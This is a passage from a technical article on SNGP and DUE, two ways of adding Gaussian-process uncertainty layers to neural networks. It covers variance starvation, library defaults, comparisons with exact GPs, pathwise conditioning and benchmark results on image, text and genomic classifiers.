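The discount delays starvation but doesn't prevent it. Starvation sets in at an N about 100 times larger for the middle column and 1,000 times larger for the last. The delay is shorter for a dataset with many ambiguous labels, because a point with predicted probability 0.5 has weight 0.25.

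The discount also limits how far the variance falls near the data. Suppose the network has fitted CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images so well that it gives the correct class of each one a probability of 0.9999. Together the images then count as only five points. Even if all 5,000 images of a class had identical features, the variance at those features would be 0.67, against 1 for an input unlike anything in the training set. With probabilities of 0.99, the variance would be 0.02. An overfitted network can therefore have a GP layer that hardly distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even without feature collapse.

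For large datasets Liu and colleagues replace the sum with a moving average over batches:

$$P \leftarrow m\,P + (1-m)\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

SNGP's ImageNet experiments use a moving average of the precision matrix, with m set to 0.999 and a starting value of 0.001 times the identity. The CIFAR and genome experiments use the exact sum. The average settles at the contribution of one typical batch, whose size doesn't depend on N. As the training set grows, the variance far from the data therefore stops shrinking, but so does the variance at the training inputs. The variance then no longer reflects the amount of training data, and the batch size sets its overall scale.

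The prior term also shrinks with every step. One pass over ImageNet in batches of 256 takes about 5,000 steps, after which a decay factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.7% of the prior term. Liu and colleagues advise testing the moving average on a small dataset first, and note that the best amplitude seems to depend on which version one uses.

For regression, SNGP uses τI + Σφφᵀ with no discount, so the first column of the table applies. The squared-error loss in its derivation fixes the noise variance at 1, so the user has to rescale either the targets or the sum to match the real noise.

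### Training DUE

van Amersfoort and colleagues started from GPDNN and removed its reduction to 25 dimensions, so in DUE the GP works directly on all 640 features of the Wide ResNet. Each class has its own GP, with its own constant mean and length scale, but all the GPs share the network and the M inducing points. These points lie in feature space, so they are 640-dimensional vectors and don't correspond to any particular image.

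Before training, the program runs 1,000 random training images through the untrained network. It groups their feature vectors with k-means and uses the M cluster centres as the initial inducing points. The initial length scale is the average distance between pairs of these vectors. Distances in 640 dimensions tend to be large, and a much shorter length scale would make every kernel value close to zero, so the inducing points would explain almost none of the data.

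Each class k then has a Gaussian q(u_k) over its function values at the inducing points, with mean m_k and covariance S_k, which start at zero and the identity. At every step the program

1. applies spectral normalization to the network,
2. computes the features of a batch of B images,
3. computes the mean and variance of each image's K logits with the inducing-point formulas, and
4. takes a gradient step on the ELBO.

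For class labels the batch estimate of the ELBO is

$$\frac{N}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log \text{softmax}(f(x_i))_{y_i}\big] - \sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u_k)\,\|\,p(u_k)\big)$$

DUE estimates the expectation by sampling the logits. Each gradient step updates the network's weights, the inducing points, every m_k and S_k, the constant means and the length scales together. At prediction time DUE draws 32 samples of the logits, averages the softmax outputs, and uses the entropy of the average as the uncertainty. Far from the inducing points, each logit returns to its constant mean with the full prior variance, so the prediction is close to uniform if the K constant means are similar.

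Unlike earlier deep kernel models, DUE needs no pretraining and uses a single learning rate for the network and the GP. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues kept the original Wide ResNet settings, including the batch size and schedule. The only new setting they searched for was the spectral norm bound.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used only ten inducing points for DUE. An epoch took 1 minute 47 seconds on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, 4% longer than the 1 minute 43 seconds for the same network with a softmax layer, and the extra time includes the spectral normalization. Accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.6% with 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 inducing points. The NLL was 0.187 with 10 points and 0.180 with 1,000, a difference they consider statistically insignificant.

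Ten inducing points can be enough because a trained classifier maps its training images to about one cluster per class. DUE on CIFAR-10 is therefore similar to a classifier that measures distances to ten centres. The test with more inducing points measured only accuracy and NLL on ordinary test images, so it doesn't show whether a larger M would improve the uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

### What each method costs

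The table leaves out the network itself, which is the same for both apart from the details of the normalization.

| | SNGP | DUE |
|---|---|---|
| Stored matrices | W (D × d), β (D × K), one D × D covariance | Inducing points (M × d), means (M × K), K covariances of M × M |
| Numbers stored for CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 7,000 |
| Operations per training step | B(dD + DK), plus BD² in the last epoch and D³ once | BdM + K(BM² + M³) |
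| Operations per prediction | dD + DK + D² | dM + KM² |
| Each extra class adds | D weights, or D + D² numbers with separate covariances | About M + M²/2 numbers |
| Settings to search | Spectral norm bound, amplitude | Spectral norm bound, M |
| Regression | Yes, with the noise variance set by hand | Yes, with the noise variance learned |
| Changes to training code | New last layer; precision update and reset; loss unchanged apart from the penalty | New last layer; ELBO as the loss; initialisation from 1,000 points |

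On CIFAR-10, neither method adds much computation. SNGP's output layer takes 1.7 million operations per prediction, compared with billions for a Wide ResNet's forward pass, and DUE's takes even fewer. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that both ran at about the speed of the plain network.

In practice, SNGP and DUE differ in their training code. SNGP keeps the usual classification loss, and adding the variance takes little extra code. DUE replaces that loss with the ELBO, so the GP influences the features from the first training step, which can help or hurt. Training on the ELBO also fits the length scale and, for regression, the noise, whereas SNGP needs default values or a search.

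DUE may be hard to scale to many classes. Liu and colleagues say that variational GPs and some other models built on spectrally normalised networks need too much computation for tasks such as ImageNet. The formulas in the table support this if M has to be as large as K. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 inducing points, the K covariances take up about 2 gigabytes. An optimiser with momentum needs three times that, about 6 gigabytes, and each processor core that Liu and colleagues used had 8 gigabytes. Factorising a separate kernel matrix for every class would take on the order of 10¹² operations per step, which is more than a ResNet-50 needs to train on a batch of 32 images.

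With only 100 inducing points, the covariances shrink to 20 megabytes and the GP's share of each step to about 10⁹ operations, well under 1% of the network's. Accuracy at this setting is unknown, because 100 inducing points would have to separate 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 experiment provides little evidence about this, since it never used fewer inducing points than classes.

The comparison is also uneven because SNGP scales by sharing one covariance across the classes. With a separate covariance per class, it would need 4.2 gigabytes and 1,000 inversions on ImageNet, so it would have the same scaling problem. DUE could also share one kernel and one S across the classes, and its ELBO would be looser but still a valid lower bound. So the claim holds for the variational GPs people had built, but it doesn't identify an inherent advantage of random features over inducing points.

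### Software and its defaults

Several open-source libraries provide an SNGP layer, and their default settings differ from the papers' in ways that change the uncertainty estimates. TensorFlow's Model Garden has one. The PyTorch version in lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.sngp* covers both regression and classification. Fortuna, a library from Amazon Web Services, has a JAX version, with further defaults in its *Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP)*.

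| Default setting | TensorFlow | lightning-uq-box | Fortuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features D | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Prior precision τ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each training point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision update | Moving average, m = 0.999 | Sum, reset every epoch | Sum |
| Prior variance of a logit | 1 | 128 | 512 |
| λ in the mean-field formula | 1 | π/8 | 1 |

All three use the regression rule, which gives each training point a weight of 1 instead of the papers' p(1 − p). With an exact sum, this makes starvation happen about 100 times sooner when typical training predictions are at 0.99. TensorFlow has a logistic option with the correct weights, but it accepts only a single logit, so it works for two classes but not for ten. None of these layers implements the multi-class rule from the 2022 paper.

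The prior variances differ because the libraries scale the cosines differently. TensorFlow multiplies them by √(2/D), lightning-uq-box divides them by 2, and Fortuna does not scale them. For an input that the training data give no information about, the default mean-field formula would divide the logits by 1.4 in TensorFlow, 7.2 in lightning-uq-box and 22.6 in Fortuna. A comment in TensorFlow's code recommends turning its scaling off inside a neural network, because the scaling changes the effective learning rate of the hidden layers. This raises TensorFlow's prior variance to 512 as well. Switching libraries or changing that flag will probably require tuning the amplitude or λ again.

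TensorFlow's moving average divides each batch's contribution by the batch size, so P approaches the average of φφᵀ over the training data. Once the prior term has faded, the variance averaged over the training inputs equals the number of feature directions that the data excite, which can be as many as 1,024. At that maximum, with λ = 1, the formula would divide the logits of familiar images by about 32. TensorFlow's official tutorial, *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP*, avoids this by using the exact sum. This requires a callback to reset P at the start of every epoch, since otherwise each training point would be counted again in every epoch. The tutorial uses λ = π/8 and mentions 3/π² as an alternative.

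TensorFlow's layer also has separate settings for the penalty on β during training, which is 10⁻⁶ by default, and the τ in the precision matrix. If the training loss is an average over the batch, that penalty corresponds to τ = 2N × 10⁻⁶, or 0.1 for 50,000 images. The mean and the variance then come from different priors unless N is 500,000, where the penalty corresponds to τ = 1.

lightning-uq-box projects the features at random to 128 dimensions and then applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each vector and divides by its standard deviation. Two inputs whose features point the same way but differ in size therefore get identical predictions and variances. This removes one kind of distance that the GP could have used, and a user who cares about it can turn the normalization off. The layer also uses orthogonal random features.

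For inducing points, the same library has a deep kernel class that takes its GP layer from van Amersfoort and colleagues' code. According to lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.deep_kernel_learning*, the user must choose M, and the class handles the k-means and length-scale initialisation from 1,000 points. The class uses an RBF kernel by default and also offers Matérn kernels.

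Its classifier differs slightly from DUE. It fits one GP per network feature, 640 for a Wide ResNet, and mixes their outputs into the class logits with a trained matrix. The number of covariance matrices then depends on the number of features d instead of the number of classes K, which would reduce it only for tasks with more classes than features. The classifier also leaves the network unconstrained, so users who want DUE's protection against feature collapse have to add spectral normalization separately.

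## Small experiments against the exact Gaussian process

SNGP and DUE put different approximations on similar networks. One way to compare the approximations is to take a problem small enough that the exact GP posterior can be computed and see which comes closer to it. The SNGP and DUE groups each ran a one-dimensional test of this kind and got opposite results.

### Two toy regressions

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP and DUE on noisy function values whose inputs fall into two groups, with no data between x = −3 and x = 3. Each model's GP took its inputs from a residual network with four layers of 128 units, and DUE had 20 inducing points. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's predictive interval was wide in the gap. With a million points from the same distribution, it was indistinguishable from the interval over the data. DUE's interval in the gap looked about the same at both sizes.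 The predictions of a deep ensemble of ten networks, which has no prior to revert to away from the data, still varied somewhat in the gap at a million points.

Liu and colleagues compared an exact GP, a variational GP with inducing points, and SNGP's random-feature layer on the same toy problem. Away from the data, the exact GP's mean went to zero and its variance rose. The random-feature GP did the same, apart from some periodic ripples. The variational GP's mean stayed negative in the gap and at both ends of the test range, and depended on where the inducing points were. Liu and colleagues did not intend the example to show that random features are better, and they say a more modern variational method might fix the problem.

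### Ripples come first, narrow intervals later

Sample size accounts for much of the difference in how random features behaved. Each weight direction that the data determine removes 1/D of the variance far from the data, and the lost variance reappears in the mean. By the law of total variance, the prior variance at an input equals the posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior mean over the datasets that the model could have produced. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data determine a fraction p = D_eff/D of the directions. Averaged over a wide region far from the data, the predictive variance is then 1 − p and the squared mean is p, whereas an exact GP would have variance 1 and mean 0. In units of the prior standard deviation:

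| Share of directions determined | Width of the interval | Typical size of the ripples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.99 |

So ripples become visible long before the interval narrows. Liu and colleagues included an exact GP in their comparison, so their training set was probably small enough to fall in the top rows.

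The ripples look like waves because errors in the approximate kernel are correlated at nearby inputs. Sutherland and Schneider derive the covariance of these errors. Far from a given training point, the errors at two inputs x and x′ have correlation k(x, x′), so the error varies about as smoothly as the function itself.

The ridge penalty also matters. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a penalty of 1 in SNGP's covariance, which amounts to assuming a noise variance of 1, but the noise in their experiment had a standard deviation of 0.1 and so a variance of 0.01. SNGP therefore gave 1,000 points the weight of ten and a million points the weight of 10,000, which helps explain why it was so uncertain at 1,000 points.

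Starvation may not fully explain why the interval vanished at a million points. In one dimension the number of determined directions grows very slowly, and the earlier example with 1,024 features still had 96% of its variance at a million points. The experiment's description does not give the number of random features, and a small number would explain the result.

The smoothness of the RBF kernel could also explain part of it. Around any point, and measuring x from there in length scales, we can write a function drawn from this GP as

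$$f(x) = e^{-x^2/2}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} z_n \frac{x^n}{\sqrt{n!}}, \qquad z_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

If we know the function's value and first seven derivatives at that point exactly, z₀ to z₇ are fixed, and the remaining variance is 0.05 two length scales away and 0.99 four length scales away. With a million points, even an exact GP would therefore be confident in the middle of a narrow gap. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted the exact GP only at 1,000 points, so we can't tell from their figure how much of SNGP's narrowing was an error.

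### Why the inducing-point GP behaved differently

DUE's interval stayed wide because its variance can't fall below the residual variance r(x), however many data points there are. It would have stayed wide even if the exact Gaussian process's interval had narrowed, so its width is weak evidence that DUE is accurate at a million points. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) derives the same residual term for a related approximation by projecting the kernel's exact features onto a smaller space.

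The negative mean in Liu and colleagues' test is harder to explain. The variational mean is $k_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}m$, which goes to zero a few length scales from every inducing point. An inducing point inside the gap shouldn't prevent this, because the data barely constrain the function there and the best q(u) keeps that value close to its prior. One possible cause is a learned constant mean, which DUE's GPs have, since predictions then return to that constant instead of zero. Another is a length scale that grew too long because there were too few inducing points. The optimiser may also have stopped before the values in the gap settled. All three causes depend on the model's setup and training, whereas starvation follows from having a finite number of Fourier features.

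### Tests with an exact reference

Other groups have compared random features with the exact GP under more controlled conditions. In their paper on sampling from GP posteriors, Wilson and colleagues fitted 2,000 random features to 4 and then to 1,000 observations of a one-dimensional function. With 1,000, the predictions away from the data were visibly worse. They used a Matérn-5/2 kernel with length scale 0.1 and noise variance 0.001. If the observations cover an interval of length 1, the kernel's spectrum implies that 1,000 of them determine about 60 of the 2,000 directions, or 3%. Based on the table above, most of the deterioration with 1,000 observations should be ripples in the mean.

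Rougher kernels need more features. *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* tests approximations with the Matérn-1/2 kernel, all using the parameters of a fitted exact GP. Random features with 20, 100 and 500 frequencies did not match the exact fit, while 100 variational Fourier features matched it to numerical precision. Random frequencies for this kernel follow a Cauchy distribution, so about 6% of them exceed ten radians per length scale and are of little use for the function's overall shape. The paper notes that the problem is less severe for smoother Matérn kernels.

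Li and colleagues fitted an exact GP with an RBF kernel to 5,000 points and used its parameters in several Fourier approximations. Where the data were sparse, random features and Gauss–Hermite quadrature features were overconfident, and Gauss–Legendre features did slightly better. The random features misjudged covariances at short distances, while the two quadrature rules did so at long distances.

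In a second test, they drew 20,000 points from two-dimensional GPs with three different length scales. Their trigonometric quadrature had the best NLL at every length scale and number of features. At the shortest length scale, 0.01, none of the methods matched the exact GP.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues tested the methods on a reconstruction of the Sun's output since 1610 that several groups have used before. They removed five segments of the series and compared each method's predictions for those segments with those of an exact GP. They used 300 random frequencies (600 features, since each frequency gives a sine and a cosine), 70 quadrature frequencies (140 features) and 140 inducing points.

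| Method | Over the data | In the removed segments |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Good | Intervals too narrow |
| Gauss–Legendre features | Good | Intervals too narrow |
| Trigonometric features | Indistinguishable from exact | Indistinguishable from exact |
| Inducing points | Smoothed over rapid oscillations | Not the main problem |

Random features did worse than the trigonometric method even with more than four times as many features. Their KL divergence from the exact GP shrank only slowly as Li and colleagues added more features. Random features failed away from the data, and inducing points failed where the function varies too quickly for them to capture, as the formulas for both methods predict.

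*Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* also measured how far inducing-point approximations are from the exact posterior, using 10,000 data points in one to four dimensions and the true kernel parameters. It compared a grid of ordinary inducing points with an equal number of Fourier inducing variables. The two had similar KL divergences in one dimension. In two or more, the ordinary points were more accurate, probably because the Fourier variables had to describe the function over a larger box, with sides 1.6 times as long and, in four dimensions, 6.6 times the volume. But the Fourier version ran faster, and the two were about equally accurate for equal computing time.

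The approximation error is very small on noisy real data when the test points come from the same source as the training data. In predicting flight delays from 10,000 records with eight inputs, an exact GP with an additive kernel had a normalised squared error of 0.8927, and its variational Fourier approximation had 0.8934. With an RBF kernel, a stochastic variational GP had an NLL of 1.354, against 1.349 for the exact GP. Both differences are far smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data. In this case, using more data helped far more than exact inference on a small subset. When the stochastic variational GP used all 5.9 million records (two thirds of them for training), its squared error fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

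### Pathwise conditioning

Pathwise conditioning avoids starvation by correcting a random-feature sample of the prior with exact kernel functions. The correction comes from Matheron's rule, which turns a joint sample of two Gaussian vectors a and b into a sample of a given that b = β:

$$(a \mid b = \beta) \;\overset{d}{=}\; a + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)\,\mathrm{Cov}(b,b)^{-1}(\beta - b)$$

To prove it for zero-mean vectors, compute the two moments of the right-hand side. The mean is Cov(a,b)Cov(b,b)⁻¹β, and the covariance is Cov(a,a) − Cov(a,b)Cov(b,b)⁻¹Cov(b,a). These are the usual conditioning formulas. Taking a = f(x) and b = f(Z) gives

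$$f_{\text{post}}(x) = f(x) + k_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\big(u - f(Z)\big), \qquad u \sim q(u)$$

To draw one function from the posterior, a program

1. draws D random weights w and sets f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, an approximate sample from the prior,
2. draws the values u at the inducing points from q(u),
3. solves one M × M system for the correction weights $v = K_{ZZ}^{-1}(u - f(Z))$, and
4. evaluates φ(x)ᵀw + k_Z(x)ᵀv at any inputs it likes.

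After the M × M factorisation, each evaluation takes time of order D + M.

The approximate prior has mean zero, so the samples have exactly the mean of the sparse GP (or of the exact GP, if one conditions on all the data). The ripples in the predicted mean are therefore gone. To find the error in the variance, let e(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) − k(x, x′) be the kernel error and $a(x) = K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_Z(x)$ the weights of the correction. Expanding the variance of f(x) − a(x)ᵀf(Z) under the approximate and the exact prior and subtracting gives

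$$e(x,x) - 2\,a(x)^\top e_Z(x) + a(x)^\top E_{ZZ}\,a(x)$$

Here $e_Z(x)$ holds the kernel errors between x and the inducing points, and $E_{ZZ}$ holds those among the inducing points. The expression is linear in the kernel error, whereas plain random features put the approximate kernel inside a matrix inverse, which can magnify the error as the dataset grows. Far from the inducing points, a(x) goes to zero and leaves only e(x, x), which is zero for sine-cosine pairs.

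In the example with one observation at x = 0, that observation has a weight of 0.12 in the prediction at x = 2. The true variance there is 0.98, and the estimate from 1,024 features in sine-cosine pairs has a standard error of 0.008.

Wilson and colleagues measured the error as the 2-Wasserstein distance to the exact posterior, a quantity that combines differences in mean and covariance and is zero only when both match. In each of 64 trials, they drew training data from a known GP and estimated the distance from 100,000 posterior samples at 1,024 random test inputs. Both methods used the same total number of basis functions, equal to 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 random features plus one function for each training point.

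The error of plain random features grew as the number of training points rose relative to the number of features, and more so in higher dimensions. The error of pathwise conditioning stayed level or fell. In a separate test on regular grids of training inputs, pathwise conditioning beat a sampler based on the Lanczos algorithm when both had the same number of points.

They also proved that the error in the covariance is at most the error of the sparse GP plus a term that shrinks as 1/√D. However, for a kernel of amplitude 1, the constant in that term is at least M(1 + M)² times another constant from Sutherland and Schneider. With M = 8 inducing points, M(1 + M)² is 648, so the bound describes how the error shrinks but gives little information about its size.

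Pathwise conditioning is most useful when an application needs samples of whole functions. Wilson and colleagues simulated a model neuron whose dynamics they had learned with a sparse GP. Sampling one step at a time and conditioning on all previous steps took 10 hours, while pathwise conditioning took 20 seconds with similar accuracy. A classifier that needs only the variance of each logit gains less, because the inducing-point formula already gives that variance in time of order M² without sampling.

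### How large an exact reference can be

Pathwise conditioning also makes near-exact uncertainty feasible on large datasets. With all N observations, each sample needs one N × N linear solve, and the resulting function can be evaluated at any number of inputs. The usual variance formula needs a new solve for each test input, so a million test inputs take a million solves, while 64 samples take only 64. But a variance estimated from 64 samples has a standard error of about 18%. Lin's 2025 dissertation combines iterative solvers with pathwise conditioning throughout. Lin notes that drawing the prior sample can also be computationally demanding, but random features make this step easy.

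Iterative solvers had reached a million points by 2019, so an exact reference for the million-point toy regression was feasible in 2021, though it would have taken far more computation than the toy models. For the 331 million taxi rides that Rathore and colleagues used in 2025, the correction weights of 64 samples would take 169 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. At around ten thousand points, exact prediction with a fixed kernel now takes under a second on one GPU, whereas the exact GPs on the flight records took several hours per run on a cluster, including fitting the kernel.

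A new approximation for fixed inputs therefore has to compete with near-exact inference on datasets of up to about a million points. On larger datasets, it has to compete mainly on uncertainty. It can still predict faster or use less memory. An exact reference remains much harder to compute for a GP trained together with a network.

### Few dimensions and a fixed kernel

Most of these experiments fix the kernel parameters at their true values or at those of a fitted exact GP. This isolates the error of the posterior approximation but doesn't reveal errors in learning the kernel, such as a model with too few inducing points tending to fit real structure as noise.

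Most also have one to four input dimensions. Wilson and colleagues tested how the error changes with the dimension d, but they spread inputs evenly over a unit cube and set the length scale to √(d/100), so two random inputs are typically about four length scales apart whatever d is. A trained classifier's features, by contrast, have hundreds of coordinates, and most training images lie in tight clusters.

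The toy classification experiments come closer to a real network. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from each of two classes in two dimensions, shaped as ovals in one problem and interlocking moons in the other. They used an exact GP classifier as the reference and sampled from its posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. SNGP, on a 12-layer residual network, produced an uncertainty map similar to the reference, with low confidence on a third group of points that was absent from the training data.

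The same GP layer without spectral normalization gave uncertainty that still depended strongly on the decision boundary. An ensemble of ten networks and a network that averaged ten passes with randomly dropped units were both confident about the unseen group. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' version of the moons problem, DUE came close to the ideal map with only four inducing points.

These problems are too small to show variance starvation in a classifier. All the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy, and confidently predicted points add little to SNGP's precision matrix. If the network gave its predictions a probability of 0.99 on all 1,000 points and the kernel amplitude were 1, the points could determine at most about ten of the 1,024 feature directions.

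## Benchmarks on image, text and genomic classifiers

An exact GP shows what the uncertainty should be on a toy problem, but nobody can compute that reference for a deep network trained on photographs or sentences. Researchers instead judge such a classifier by its accuracy, its calibration and how well it detects inputs from a different dataset. Most of SNGP's benchmarks date from 2020 to 2022 and come from its own developers. DUE's main classification test, from 2021, uses a single pair of image datasets. Other groups have since retrained SNGP and got less favourable results.

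### SNGP with each part removed

Liu and colleagues trained four versions of each classifier: the plain network, one with only spectral normalization, one with only a GP output layer, and SNGP, which has both. They averaged the scores over ten random seeds. For images they used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

For text they fine-tuned the language model BERT on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant with 150 services, and used requests that no service covers as the unfamiliar inputs. For genomics they trained a convolutional network to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, and used sequences from 60 other classes as the unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark's designers had separated these classes from the first ten by year of discovery.

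| | Plain | Spectral normalization only | GP layer only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| CLINC | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Genomics | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
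| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CLINC | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Genomics | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On images, all versions stayed within 0.2 points of the plain network's accuracy, and the GP layer produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding spectral normalization to the GP layer changed the CIFAR scores by less than the spread between seeds. On ImageNet, spectral normalization without a GP layer more than doubled the ECE. The bound on the image networks was too loose to guarantee that they preserve distances, so the small effect on CIFAR is not surprising.

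With BERT, the GP layer and spectral normalization depend on each other. The GP layer alone raised AUROC from 0.897 to 0.941 but tripled the ECE, while the combination had the best AUROC and ECE. Spectral normalization applied only to one dense layer near BERT's output, so a single unconstrained layer may be enough to degrade the features that a GP layer receives.

On the genomic data, spectral normalization improved calibration more than the GP layer did, and it also raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%. The bound was even looser than for images, so spectral normalization probably helped by regularizing training. No version detected new bacteria well. An AUROC of 0.672 means that a sequence from an unknown class gets a higher uncertainty than one from a known class about two times in three. Liu and colleagues note that 60% to 80% of the sequences in real samples can come from unknown classes.

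### How much of the gain is rescaling

Some of the improvement in ECE might have been possible without a GP, because SNGP's correction to the logits would be temperature scaling if the predictive variance were the same for every input. Gillis and Trappenberg call temperature scaling a strong baseline that needs almost no computation and preserves accuracy.

Liu and colleagues liken the kernel amplitude, which they tuned on held-out data, to a temperature. They made no such adjustment to the plain network, and their comparison does not include a temperature-scaled network. On CIFAR-100, the plain network was 80.4% accurate with an ECE of 0.107. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 91%, and a single temperature could have closed the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

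Results on corrupted images are better evidence for the GP layer. Liu and colleagues tested on copies of the test sets with added noise, blur and similar damage. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.258 for the plain network and 0.060 for SNGP. A temperature fitted on clean images can't adapt to the damage, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a network calibrated this way can remain confidently wrong when the data shift. A GP layer can adapt if its variance rises on damaged images, but without a temperature-scaled control we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the variance.

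The AUROC gains have a similar problem, because a single temperature can change the ranking of inputs by confidence, though only with more than two classes.

On ImageNet, SNGP cut the ECE by more than half compared with the plain network, but lowered the NLL only from 0.939 to 0.93. This NLL reduction means that the geometric mean probability of the true label rose from 39.1% to 39.5%.

### Comparisons with ensembles and data augmentation

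Liu and colleagues also trained deep ensembles of ten plain networks and of ten SNGP networks. On unmodified test data, the plain ensemble had a better NLL than a single SNGP network on every dataset, and the SNGP ensemble was better still:

| Test NLL | SNGP | Ensemble of plain networks | Ensemble of SNGP networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.149 | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.761 | 0.674 | 0.635 |
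| ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.857 | 0.851 |
| CLINC | 1.218 | 1.062 | 0.918 |
| Genomics | 0.417 | 0.373 | 0.357 |

On corrupted images, SNGP had a better NLL than the plain ensemble for CIFAR-10 (0.745 against 0.768) and CIFAR-100 (1.919 against 2.078), but a worse one for ImageNet (3.03 against 2.82).

Whether SNGP or a plain ensemble is better at detecting unfamiliar images depends on how much those images differ from the training data. SNGP was better at detecting images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.947 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 against 0.812 for CIFAR-100. The ensemble was better, by 0.012 and 0.016, when the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR dataset, whose photographs look similar. These results are consistent with the idea that a GP layer mainly raises uncertainty far from the training data, while ensemble members disagree most near the class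 boundaries.

Ensembles of SNGP networks were sometimes worse calibrated than a single network. The ECE rose from 0.013 for one network to 0.039 for an ensemble of ten on ImageNet, and from 0.019 to 0.049 on the genomic data. Averaging members that disagree lowers the confidence, so an average of well-calibrated members is probably underconfident and would need recalibration.

Data augmentation was a strong alternative to SNGP on images. AugMix trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each picture. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it reduced the plain network's ECE from 0.153 to 0.035 and raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5%. SNGP without AugMix had an ECE of 0.099. On corrupted CIFAR-100, SNGP alone had a lower ECE than AugMix alone (0.060 against 0.131). Liu and colleagues note that the corrupted CIFAR images lie close to the augmented training images, which favours AugMix. For DNA sequences,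 nobody has an equally good set of alterations that preserve the label.

### DUE on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with other methods by training on CIFAR-10 and testing how well the uncertainty picked out SVHN images. They averaged five runs and used the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the uncertainty score. Liu and colleagues ran the same pair of datasets with the same type of network, so the two sets of results can stand side by side:

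| Model | Accuracy (van Amersfoort) | AUROC (van Amersfoort) | AUROC (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 0.946 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6% (five networks) | 0.967 (five networks) | 0.947 (ten networks) |

In van Amersfoort and colleagues' runs, DUE clearly beat SNGP and came close to the ensemble with a fifth of its training time. But SNGP's developers measured 0.960 for SNGP, which matches DUE's score to within the noise. Their SNGP score is 0.020 higher than van Amersfoort and colleagues', almost three times the combined standard error if both groups report standard errors, so different seeds are unlikely to explain the gap. Their ensemble score is 0.020 lower. As a result, the ensemble beats SNGP by 0.027 in van Amersfoort and colleagues' table and loses to it by 0.013 in the SNGP developers' table.

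The groups used different training schedules and different scores. Liu and colleagues ranked images by the highest class probability. When they switched to the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the size of the logits as well as their differences, SNGP's AUROC rose from 0.960 to 0.984. This change is larger than the gap between DUE and SNGP in either comparison, so the evidence does not show that inducing points detect unfamiliar images better than random features do.

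DUE's error rate was 4.4%, about a sixth higher than the plain network's 3.8%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did not include a calibration score in their comparison with other classifiers.

Their evidence for the feature constraint is also weak, because the test in which the AUROC of stochastic variational DKL rose from 0.498 to 0.959 also changed the network. Liu and colleagues removed only the spectral normalization from the Wide ResNet, and AUROC was 0.964 without it and 0.960 with it. Liu and colleagues' GP layer uses random features, so this does not test DKL directly, but it suggests that much of DKL's improvement came from the change of network.

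### Independent tests under shift

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) ran the first outside test of several single-pass methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They tested whether the uncertainty still identifies wrong predictions as images gradually degrade. For CIFAR, they used 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also tested semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, on corrupted street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator with falling light and increasing rain. To use SNGP for segmentation, they applied the same GP layer at every position in the image.

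The scores below are AUROCs for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Postels and colleagues call this calibration, although AUROC measures only ranking. DDU, in the last row, uses the density of the features.

| Method | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-100 corrupted | Cityscapes corrupted | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
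| Dropout sampling | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
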